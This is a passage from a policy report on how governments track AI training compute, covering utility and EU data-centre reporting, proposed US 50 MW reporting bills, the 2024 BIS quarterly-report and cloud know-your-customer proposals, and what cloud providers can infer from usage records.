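### Reports from utilities and grid operators

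The government can collect electricity records from utilities as well as from their customers. EIA already surveys utilities every year, but their sales normally fall under broad headings such as residential, commercial and industrial. That will change under the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners*. Edwards (2026) writes in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that utilities would have to report their electricity sales to data centres separately.

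EIA could then reconcile the two surveys, much as the nuclear database compares a sender's report with a receiver's. If the utilities in a state reported far higher sales than the data centres' answers implied, somebody would have to explain the difference. But if a utility reported only one total for all its data-centre customers, EIA could not tell which of them had left something out. The utility's sales would also exclude power from a gas plant on the site.

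Grid regulators are collecting information on individual sites too. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. Such a register could be more useful than a national average for locating frontier training, if the grid regulator is allowed to share it.

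Data-centre developers in Texas have been much more willing to report information confidentially than to let it be published. In 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent data-centre projects more than 250 questions on the governor's instructions. It promised to keep individual answers confidential, and 95% of the projects responded. ERCOT then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. By 3 December only six had indicated that they might agree, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Because some developers seemed worried about revealing where their sites were, ERCOT offered to publish only the county. The 95% response rate is high for such a long questionnaire, but it does not show whether the answers are accurate, and outsiders who might notice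 errors will not see most of them.

### Europe's database and the 50-megawatt bills

Under the European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report to a European database, directly or through a national scheme. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May. Operators report the site's owner and location, floor area, installed power, energy and water use, and the volume of data stored and processed. They do not have to list their customers or the models those customers train. The public sees only aggregate figures from the database.

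The European reporting threshold is half the one EIA has proposed, and the law makes reporting compulsory. Member states enforce the requirement and set their own penalties, so the consequences of not reporting may vary by country. The Commission can see which operators have filed, but identifying those that have not requires an independent list of sites, which could come from utilities, planning authorities or satellite images.

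Two US bills would create a mandatory public report run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced H.R. 9183 in June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced the Senate version, S. 4727, a day later. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the House bill covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses AI infrastructure and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. Operators would report the full range of their environmental impacts every year, and EPA would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information.

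If an operator failed to report, EPA would first contact it about correcting the failure. EPA could impose a penalty only if the report was still missing six months after its due date. The penalty would depend on the facility's size and the length of the delay, but the bill sets no amounts, so no one could judge in advance whether paying would be cheaper than reporting. The bill also provides no extra money for the work. A six-month delay may be tolerable for environmental statistics, but a developer could complete two 90-day training runs in that time.

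Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. A 2024 version proposed only a voluntary reporting system, with no power threshold and no penalties.

### What electricity reveals about compute

Large data centres are hard to hide. A Harvard-led study started from 675 candidate sites in a commercial database and used satellite images and maps of building footprints to confirm 403 large American ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*, the researchers then estimated consumption by multiplying each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and an assumed level of use. The average capacity was 39.9 MW and the total was 82 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. At full power all year, the sites would have used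 about 141 TWh, so the estimate assumes that they ran at roughly 58% of capacity on average. An error in that assumption would change the total in proportion, and there is no public record to check it against.

Such estimates can differ widely, as they do for Virginia. Aldern's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* reports that the study's sites account for about 15% of the state's electricity sales, while the state's largest utility put data centres at 28% of its own sales. Both figures may be right, because they are shares of different totals and the study left out smaller sites and any it could not verify. Metered data would resolve much of the uncertainty.

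Getting from electricity to compute takes one more step. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts. Suppose that with its share of the servers, network and cooling each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, and that it runs at 40% utilisation, as in the earlier example. The power available to a site then gives a rough idea of the training runs it could support:

| Power of the site | H100 chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
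|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW (EU reporting threshold) | about 360 | 27 months | 22 years |
| 1 MW (proposed EIA threshold) | about 710 | 13 months | 11 years |
| 28 MW (the 20,000-chip cluster) | 20,000 | 15 days | 146 days |
| 50 MW (threshold in the US bills) | about 35,700 | 8 days | 82 days |

The European and EIA thresholds are low enough to cover practically any single site that could host a frontier training run, but the 50 MW threshold is too high to do so. The operator of the 20,000-chip cluster would not have to report it under the bills if it were on its own site. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the amount of training possible below any fixed power threshold grows with each generation.

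Estimating compute from electricity use is less reliable than the reverse. An A100, the generation before the H100, has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second and draws 400 watts, so it performs a little over half as much arithmetic per unit of electricity as the newer chip. A regulator that knows only a site's consumption could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost two, even before accounting for utilisation. Cryptocurrency mining makes the problem worse, because Bitcoin machines can draw as much power as an AI cluster but are useless for training models. The hardware questions in the miners' survey would have resolved this uncertainty, and the server questions in a data-centre survey could do the same if EIA asks for chip types and numbers.

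Annual figures also don't show when the electricity was used. The 20,000-chip cluster would use about 60 gigawatt-hours in a 90-day training run, but a site's yearly total would not separate that from inference. Hourly meter readings would show when the machines were busy, though not who was using them. At SpaceX's Colossus II, a single electricity figure would combine the company's own training with Anthropic's rented use.

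## The 2024 US proposal for quarterly reports on models and computing clusters

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed that companies report their largest training runs and computing clusters to it every quarter. With these reports, BIS would not have needed to estimate them from electricity use. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls and surveys industries that matter to the military. Its proposal was meant to carry out part of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS never finished the rule.

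### What the 2023 order required

Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report. The first was for companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who owned and held the weights (the trained model's parameters), and explain how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's dangerous abilities and flaws.

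Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have had to file the second report, giving the cluster's location and total computing power. This duty covered custodians as well as developers, so the government could have learned of a cluster even if the company training models on it reported nothing.

Biden set thresholds for both reports that would apply until the department wrote its own. He also ordered a proposal, under a different statute, on cloud providers' foreign customers.

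### The two triggers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) kept the order's two main numbers but changed some of the conditions attached to them.

| Subject | Temporary threshold in the 2023 order | BIS proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
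| Model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical peak | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Links between machines | Over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Site | A single data centre | No such condition |

The higher link-speed threshold would have exempted a cluster with 200 Gbit/s links, however many chips it had. Dropping the single-site condition would have widened the requirement, since a company could no longer have avoided reporting by spreading a cluster over neighbouring buildings. Machines counted as one cluster if they were "transitively connected", meaning that two machines were in the same cluster if fast links joined both to a third. An owner could still have divided a large cluster into two smaller ones by putting a slower link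 between the halves, though this would have slowed any training run that used both.

The first trigger covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, although the order was about dual-use models. A company training a weather model above that threshold would have had to notify BIS and then explain that the model was harmless. That small burden is justified because it keeps the decision to report from depending on the developer's own opinion of its model. The proposed rule also defined training broadly, as any process by which a model learns from data, and explicitly included fine-tuning, which adapts a model after its main training run. But it did not specify whether a developer had to add the stages together. A main run of 8 × 10^25 operations followed by later stages totaling 4 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold only if they were combined.

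The proposal also did not define "possession" of a cluster. Where a financing company owns the chips that Anthropic rents, several companies might have reported the same cluster, which would have let BIS compare their reports. Alternatively, each company might have concluded that another had to report it.

The reporting duty depended on the company's nationality, not the location of the machines. It applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and individuals in the United States. Anthropic would have had to report a large enough training run on its rented capacity in Norway. A foreign company training in Texas might not have had to report, but the American owner of the cluster would have had to report the hardware.

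### How many chips make a reportable cluster

With the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the cluster threshold works out as:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

The answer depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each value. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them at once.

| Number format | Peak of one H100, in trillion operations per second | H100s needed for 10^20 per second |
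|---|---|---|
| TF32, a reduced version of 32-bit | 495 | 202,000 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 50,500 |

BIS settled two other counting questions, each of which can change the result by a factor of two. Chips multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, which BIS counted as two operations. It also excluded "sparsity", in which the chip skips zero values. Chip makers often advertise peak speeds that assume the chip can skip half the values, which doubles the figure.

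The proposal did not specify a number format for its computing cluster threshold. The threshold referred to the "theoretical maximum" for AI training, which suggests the fastest format that a developer could use for training. On an H100 that would be 8-bit, and the threshold would be about 50,500 chips. A company with 75,000 H100s would have had to report under that reading, but not if it measured performance in 16-bit. BIS's export controls already avoided this problem by rating chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either format, because halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed.

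At 16-bit precision, a cluster just over the threshold would need about 141 MW of power, using the earlier estimate of 1.4 kW per chip. At 40% utilisation, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example is below the threshold in every format in the table. Its user would have had to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations, but its owner would not have had to report the cluster, so BIS would have had no cluster report to compare with the user's report.

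### From notice to answers

The proposal would have required a company to email BIS a short notice on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October if it was engaged in a reportable activity or planned one within the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to resubmit an answer after being told it was incomplete, and seven days, extendable on request, to answer further questions that clarified an earlier answer.

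The questions had to cover training plans, model weights, security measures and red-team results, all of which were subjects in the executive order, and BIS could add others. The required subjects did not include the location and capacity of clusters, although the order had specifically asked for them, so BIS would have had to add questions to get that information.

BIS described a planned activity as one that a company had "the intent" to carry out in the next six months, but did not say how firm the intent had to be. A signed contract for chips would presumably count, and a slide in a presentation to investors might not. The threshold matters because early notice was the scheme's main advantage. If a developer knew in April that it would start a training run on 1 October, BIS could have had detailed answers by mid-May.

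Suppose instead that the developer decides on 1 May to start a 90-day run on 1 June. Its next notice is due on 15 July, the 45th day of the run. If BIS sends its questions that day, the answers are due on 14 August, and a corrected version could arrive on 28 August, the day before the run ends. The proposal did not require the developer to wait for BIS before starting or continuing the run.

Because of a drafting flaw, the proposed rule could have missed short training runs. A developer with 101,000 H100s could decide on a run, start it and finish it between two quarterly notices. BIS explained that it wanted reports on activities that had occurred during the quarter as well as planned ones, but the clause on these notices required companies to identify only activities planned for the following six months. BIS could easily have fixed this in a final version.

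A company that filed a notice and then had nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. A company that had never filed would not have had to confirm anything, so BIS would have received nothing from either a company with no large training runs or one that was hiding them.

### The survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began collecting information before it proposed the rule. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Its *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls this survey a pilot. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, major developers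 and compute providers had sent in initial answers by the time BIS proposed the rule.

Little else about the survey is public. BIS did not say in the proposal how many companies it had surveyed, which ones they were or what it had learned from them. The law on these surveys prohibits publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024. That range is surprisingly wide given that BIS had just surveyed the industry, but it may have avoided a precise number to protect the answers.

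On the same day that BIS sent its survey, OMB approved the emergency survey of cryptocurrency miners that a court stopped within a month. BIS was in a better position because OMB had already approved its surveys of defence-related industries as a group, and BIS planned to use the same approval for the quarterly reports. BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, an average of at least 333 hours each if there were no more than 15 companies.

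Relying on the existing approval had its own risk. Most BIS surveys cover topics such as employment, supply chains and finances, with a few questions specific to one industry. A company could have argued that permanent quarterly reports on model testing were a new collection of information that needed its own approval. If a court had agreed, BIS could not have penalised anyone for not filing them.

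### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 provided the legal authority for both the survey and the proposed rule. The Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence, for example by making companies fill government orders first. Section 705 also lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can require any person to file reports and keep records, can inspect books, premises and property, and can take sworn testimony. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department.

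Section 705 combines the powers to require reports, demand documents and inspect sites. BIS proposed to use only the first. Its rule would not have included audits or site visits or required cloud providers to keep usage logs, though BIS could have used the other two powers in a particular case.

The penalties are much weaker. A person who wilfully fails to comply with section 705 faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial to a company that spends billions of dollars on compute. Prison might worry the executive who signs the answers, but prosecutors would have to prove the failure was deliberate. A company that had measured its chips' performance in 16-bit rather than 8-bit arithmetic would have a good defence.

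It is less clear that the Act covers commercial AI development. BIS argued that manufacturers of aircraft, missiles and surveillance equipment already use AI, and that the government must therefore know how many companies can build advanced models and whether those models are reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might use such models. The Act expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and it gives the president wide discretion to decide what information is necessary.

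This argument works well for questions about the number of developers, their computing capacity and their protection against theft. It is weaker for test results on whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, which concern public danger more than military supply. BIS anticipated this objection and said such results would show whether the government needed to invest in countermeasures. A critic could answer that this reasoning would cover nearly any dangerous product. The permanent reporting schedule also made the scheme look more like supervision of an industry than a study of it. No court ruled on these questions before Trump revoked the order, but a single survey would probably have been easier to defend than the quarterly reports.

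### Whether the power is still in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not include section 705 in its list of exempt provisions. The expiring provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. If the quarterly scheme had been running, BIS would have had no power to demand the notice due on 15 October 2025.

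Congress then renewed the Act until 30 January 2026, and again until 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend it to 2031. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, when the Congressional Research Service published *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

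The administration has acted since September as if the power still exists. CBS News reports in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that Trump invoked the Act in late October to spend $150 million on increasing fuel production. The law firm Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) identifies the provision he used as section 303, which expires at the same time as section 705. According to Newsroom America, BIS and the Department of War started surveying about 500 manufacturers in November. BIS normally relies on section 705 for such surveys.

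All this suggests that Congress extended the Act again, perhaps only briefly. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the current stopgap funding law and several other temporary authorisations expire on 11 December 2026. If the Act's extension was part of that package, BIS could lose the power to demand information within days, unless Congress acts first.

### Objections to the scheme

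BIS took public comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about the schedule, how answers would be stored, and the thresholds. An agency normally responds to comments when it publishes a final rule. BIS never published one, so critics got no formal reply, and BIS's side of the argument comes from the proposal itself.

BIS defended the quarterly schedule as a compromise between timely information and a predictable workload. The example of the June training run shows how late the answers could still arrive. A duty to notify BIS a fixed number of days before any large run would have reduced this delay better than more frequent reports, which would add paperwork even when nothing had changed.

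Keeping the answers secret was a harder problem. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive", and a complete set of answers would have described the country's largest clusters and how developers protected their most valuable models. The Act restricts official disclosure but does not prevent hacking, and BIS had not yet decided how to store the material. BIS could have reduced the risk by leaving the most detailed security information at the companies' premises and sending officials to read it there, which section 705 would have allowed.

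BIS said it would update the thresholds as technology changed, which might also limit the number of companies that had to report. It argued that the rule would put little burden on small businesses because 10^26 operations exceeded the compute used to train "all or virtually all" models then in use. The first reports on training might therefore have covered few models or none, though they would have become more useful as more models crossed the threshold.

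The proposal gave less attention to verification. BIS could have compared a developer's account of a training run with a custodian's report on the cluster, but only if both the run and the cluster exceeded their reporting thresholds. Even then, the custodian would have reported the cluster's capacity, while the developer's compute total depended on how much of that capacity the run used. To find an undeclared run, BIS would have had to ask custodians for customer names and usage records. It could probably have done so under its right to add questions, but the proposal did not make such requests routine.

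### How the proposal ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That removed the temporary thresholds and the instruction to collect the reports. The BIS rule was still only a proposal at the time and has never bound anyone. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still lists it as proposed.

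The revocation left in place section 705 and the older order delegating its powers to the Commerce Department. While the Act remains in force, BIS could send AI companies another survey without new legislation, though it would need the administration's support. A permanent reporting rule would take longer because BIS would at least have to consider the comments on its old proposal, and would probably have to start again with new thresholds.

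### What the federal government has in late 2026

Under Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government asks developers for early access to advanced models instead of reports on their compute. Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 and told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under that framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model", a status that depends on a classified test of the model's ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

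The order has no compute threshold and does not mention reports on training runs or clusters. Under its terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. Its test may identify a dangerous model that used little compute, which the 2024 rule would have missed. But officials see a model only if its developer volunteers it, and probably only after most of the training is over. Under the 2024 rule, they could have learned of a run up to six months before it began. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary design would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

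Outsiders had trouble judging the framework because the administration kept it confidential. In a letter of 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked Trump to publish it. Some developers had agreed to give the government early access before the June order. According to the consultancy EY, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with several of them on 5 May.

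On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
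2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

The results therefore go to the board, not to a government agency. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is not a law and does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it adds no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". An outside auditor might see compute records while checking a company's controls, but the company would have no duty to pass them on to the government.

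Neither the June order nor the accord requires anyone to report compute. The accord's signatories would also be a poor basis for a reporting scheme. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which supply much of the computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI rent, did not sign. Nvidia signed, but its promises cover model safety, not its records of who bought chips.

The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the Force has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Even if the four commitments became law, the government would not learn from them who was training large models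 unless Congress added a duty to report compute.

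## The US proposal to make cloud providers report foreign customers' training runs

In January 2024, eight months before it proposed quarterly reports from developers, BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those that trained large AI models. The proposal followed two presidential orders. In January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to require the identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks and abandoning them before investigators could identify the hackers. President Biden's 2023 order added the reports on training.

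Both duties rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate transactions involving foreign interests once he has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad. The rule therefore covered only foreign customers. BIS could not easily have used its export controls instead. CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that the agency does not consider cloud computing services to be exports.

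### Identity checks on foreign customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) applied to American companies offering "infrastructure as a service": processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. The definition covered free trials and cheap virtual servers as well as AI clusters. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and the IP addresses used to access the account.

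Providers would then have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign beneficial owners, meaning people who have substantial control over the customer or own at least 25% of it. Providers could have designed their own checks, as long as these gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would have had to keep the verification records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Every year, they would also have had to certify that their procedures were up to date and say how often they had failed to identify a foreign customer.

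Providers would have had to decide which customers were foreign before verifying the information they relied on. A foreign developer could have set up a company in Delaware, named an American as its owner and passed for a domestic customer. BIS asked the public whether the required information was enough to distinguish foreign customers from domestic ones. The 25% ownership test would also have found no owner for a company with five equal shareholders, so the provider would have had to work out whether any of them controlled it.

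### The report on a training run

The proposal gave a provider 15 days to report a "covered transaction", counted from the transaction or from when the provider learned of it. A covered transaction was any deal with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Signing a contract for such a run counted as one. If a foreign developer signed a contract on 1 March to use chips from 1 June, BIS would have had the report by 16 March. Under the later quarterly scheme, a developer planning the same run would have sent a short notice by 15 April and detailed answers in mid-May.

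In one of the rule's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train a covered model. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines housed in a third company's building. The company training the model must report this, but the third company does not have to.

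The report went well beyond what a cloud provider normally knows:

| Subject | What the provider had to report | What its own records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, owners, address, contact and payment details, IP addresses with the time of each access | Most of it, if the customer told the truth |
| Size of the run | Estimated number of operations | An estimate from chips and hours |
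| Timing | Expected start and completion dates | The rental period |
| Hardware | Model of the main AI chip | The exact answer |
| Security | How the developer protects the model's weights, and any serious breach in the past four years | Very little |

The provider would have had to certify that all this was "true, correct, and complete", although it could learn about the customer's past security breaches only by asking the customer. That part of the provider's report would therefore have been the customer's self-report.

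BIS defined a provider's "knowledge" to include awareness that something was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid reporting by deliberately ignoring the evidence. But the rule did not require providers to monitor their customers for signs of training, and it required them to keep identity records for two years but not logs of the chips and hours customers used. A provider without usage logs would have had little evidence to give BIS if a customer denied training a large model.

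The rule also set no compute threshold. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as technology changed. Until it did, Biden's order supplied a temporary test, which required both a run of more than 10^26 operations and a single-site cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples was too slow to meet this test, so its provider would not have had to report a run even if it exceeded 10^26 operations.

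### Foreign resellers and subsidiaries

BIS has little direct power over foreign resellers, so its proposal relied on American providers' contracts with them. Providers could deal only with foreign resellers that ran their own identity checks, and had to make them report covered transactions within 15 days. The provider then had to pass each report to BIS within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller did not correct a failure to report, the provider had to suspend its service. If a reseller failed to maintain its identity checks, the provider had to end the relationship within 30 days.

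This could work well where a reseller depends on a single American supplier. It is less reliable in a longer chain of resellers, because BIS defined a foreign reseller as one that has an account with an American provider. A second reseller, renting from the first, might not have met that definition.

Foreign subsidiaries of American providers did not count as American providers either, after several companies argued that including them would exceed the 2021 order. A subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity might still have counted as a foreign reseller, but customers of a subsidiary that owned its data centre could have trained models there without any report.

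### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 20,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $86 million, so the penalty for failing to report the deal could reach about $173 million. By comparison, the maximum fine under the Defense Production Act is $10,000. Deliberate violations could also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

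Commerce could also have banned or restricted accounts for foreign persons, or for whole countries, with a record of using American cloud services in cyberattacks. Providers would not have had to act until 180 days after the decision, long enough for two 90-day training runs. Because this power depended on past malicious use, it would have been of little help against a developer with a clean record and a dangerous model.

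### Status in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on the proposed rule until 29 April 2024, and there is no sign that it ever finished the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a copy from March 2025, lists it as proposed and not enacted. A later draft from the U.S. Congress (2026), dated 11 January, would have ordered Commerce to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. That order would have been largely redundant if such a rule had been in force.

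When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction to collect reports on training but left his own 2021 order in place. Commerce could still complete the identity checks under that order, but to require reports on training it would need a new instruction or a new argument that IEEPA already allows them. The export rule of November 2026, described in a later section, deals with customer checks at foreign data centres.

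Congress may give BIS another source of authority through the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. According to CM Trade Law, the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology, issue licences for it and impose penalties. It had not become law by November, when several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

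### The case for using cloud providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that renting out chips gives a government more control than selling them. A seller can't take back an exported chip or decide how the buyer uses it, but a cloud provider can see how much compute each customer is using and cut off access at any time. The paper therefore opposes a ban on Chinese customers and favors monitoring them and restricting those that pose a real risk.

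Their scheme would have covered far fewer accounts than the BIS identity checks, but it would have included domestic customers as well as foreign ones. It would have applied to customers using about as much compute as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers would track each customer's total and start the checks before it reached the threshold. They would identify the company, its directors and its owners, ask what the compute was for, and tell the government about high-risk customers. Warning signs included unclear funding and a request for much more compute than current leading models needed. Such a request could alert officials to a sudden advance in AI even if the customer was respectable.

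Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers. Providers would act as record keepers, holding usage data that investigators could consult after an incident. They would also act as verifiers, checking customers' identities and whether a developer's report matched the compute it had used, and as enforcers, refusing service to customers that broke the rules. Airlines already do similar work for governments when they keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding.

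The 2024 rule used only part of this. It required providers to check identities and file reports, but not verification of what customers said about their own training. It also did not cover American customers, although Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record keeping and checks to them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are responsible for many of the largest models, are both American, so BIS would have received no reports under the rule on the compute they rent.

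Having providers enforce the rules is harder to justify than having them report, because a mistaken shutdown can destroy months of training, while a mistaken report causes the customer some embarrassment and paperwork. Google and Amazon both supply Anthropic and compete with it, and neither should decide alone whether Anthropic may continue a run. It would be safer for a provider to report its suspicion and cut off the customer only when an agency or court tells it to.

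### What a provider can infer without reading files

Cloud providers bill for chips by the hour, which gives them a way to screen customers without looking at their code or data. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed performs about 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour:

10^26 ÷ (3.56 × 10^18) ≈ 28 million chip-hours

At a more realistic 40% utilisation, the same run would take about 70 million chip-hours. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, would lower the minimum to 14 million. A provider can therefore be sure that any customer who has used fewer than 14 million H100-hours has not reached 10^26 FLOP on the provider's machines. At $2 an hour, that many hours would cost $28 million, so this test would rule out almost all customers.

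For the few customers that remain, the provider has to judge whether they are training a model or running one for users. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster and how its chips connect, since customers usually specify these when they order. Traffic and power records can provide further evidence.

| What the provider can see | Why it suggests training | Another possible explanation |
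|---|---|---|
| Thousands of chips rented as one block with very fast links | Chips training one model must constantly exchange results | A large scientific simulation |
| Heavy traffic between the chips and little to the outside | Training has no outside users to answer | Processing a large store of documents with a finished model |
| Steady power use day and night for weeks | A training run seldom pauses | A service with users in every time zone |
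| Regular bursts of data sent to storage | Developers save copies of a model during training | Routine backups |

None of these signs is conclusive alone, but an innocent customer would rarely show all four. A provider is more likely to miss a training run than to flag an innocent customer. Some training methods have a model write huge numbers of answers and then learn from the best ones, so much of the work looks like inference. A customer could also try to hide a run by adding fake traffic or varying its power use, though it would pay for the wasted chip time.

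Even if a provider correctly concludes that a customer is training a model, its records don't identify the model or show whether the customer has tested it for dangerous abilities. Two customers with separate accounts might also be working on the same model, and each would look like a smaller project. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware to keep a customer's data unreadable even to the provider. Heim and colleagues hope that further research will make this technology useful to regulators by letting customers prove particular facts about a run without revealing anything else.

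### Cost, privacy and customers who leave

Banks' experience suggests that identity checks can become very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. They reply that their scheme would affect a handful of large customers and providers that could easily afford it. This is a good answer for their scheme but not for the 2024 rule, which required checks on a foreign customer renting a single cheap server. BIS could have saved most of the expense by checking only large users, but that would have defeated the purpose of the 2021 order, because a hacker may need only one server.

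The privacy objection also applies mainly to the identity checks. Providers learn nothing new by counting chip-hours, but the checks would have created large files of names, payment details and access times, which are attractive to thieves and awkward under European data protection law. BIS proposed that providers restrict access to employees who needed it. It also asked whether providers should delete the data of customers who turned out to be American, which would have been a sensible addition.

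Customers, especially those with something to hide, might also avoid the checks by renting from foreign providers. When the Commerce Department first sought comments in 2021, some respondents warned that the threat of restrictions on accounts would drive foreign customers to do this. Egan and Heim answer that most cloud providers are American and that the United States strongly influences the supply of chips, which gives it time to persuade other governments to adopt similar rules. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme will succeed only if other countries join.

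A developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider to report on it. Egan and Heim suggest that companies might monitor and record their internal use under the same scheme, but this would be self-reporting. For a foreign developer whose data centre is abroad, the remaining independent evidence is the chip seller's record and whatever the export licence requires.

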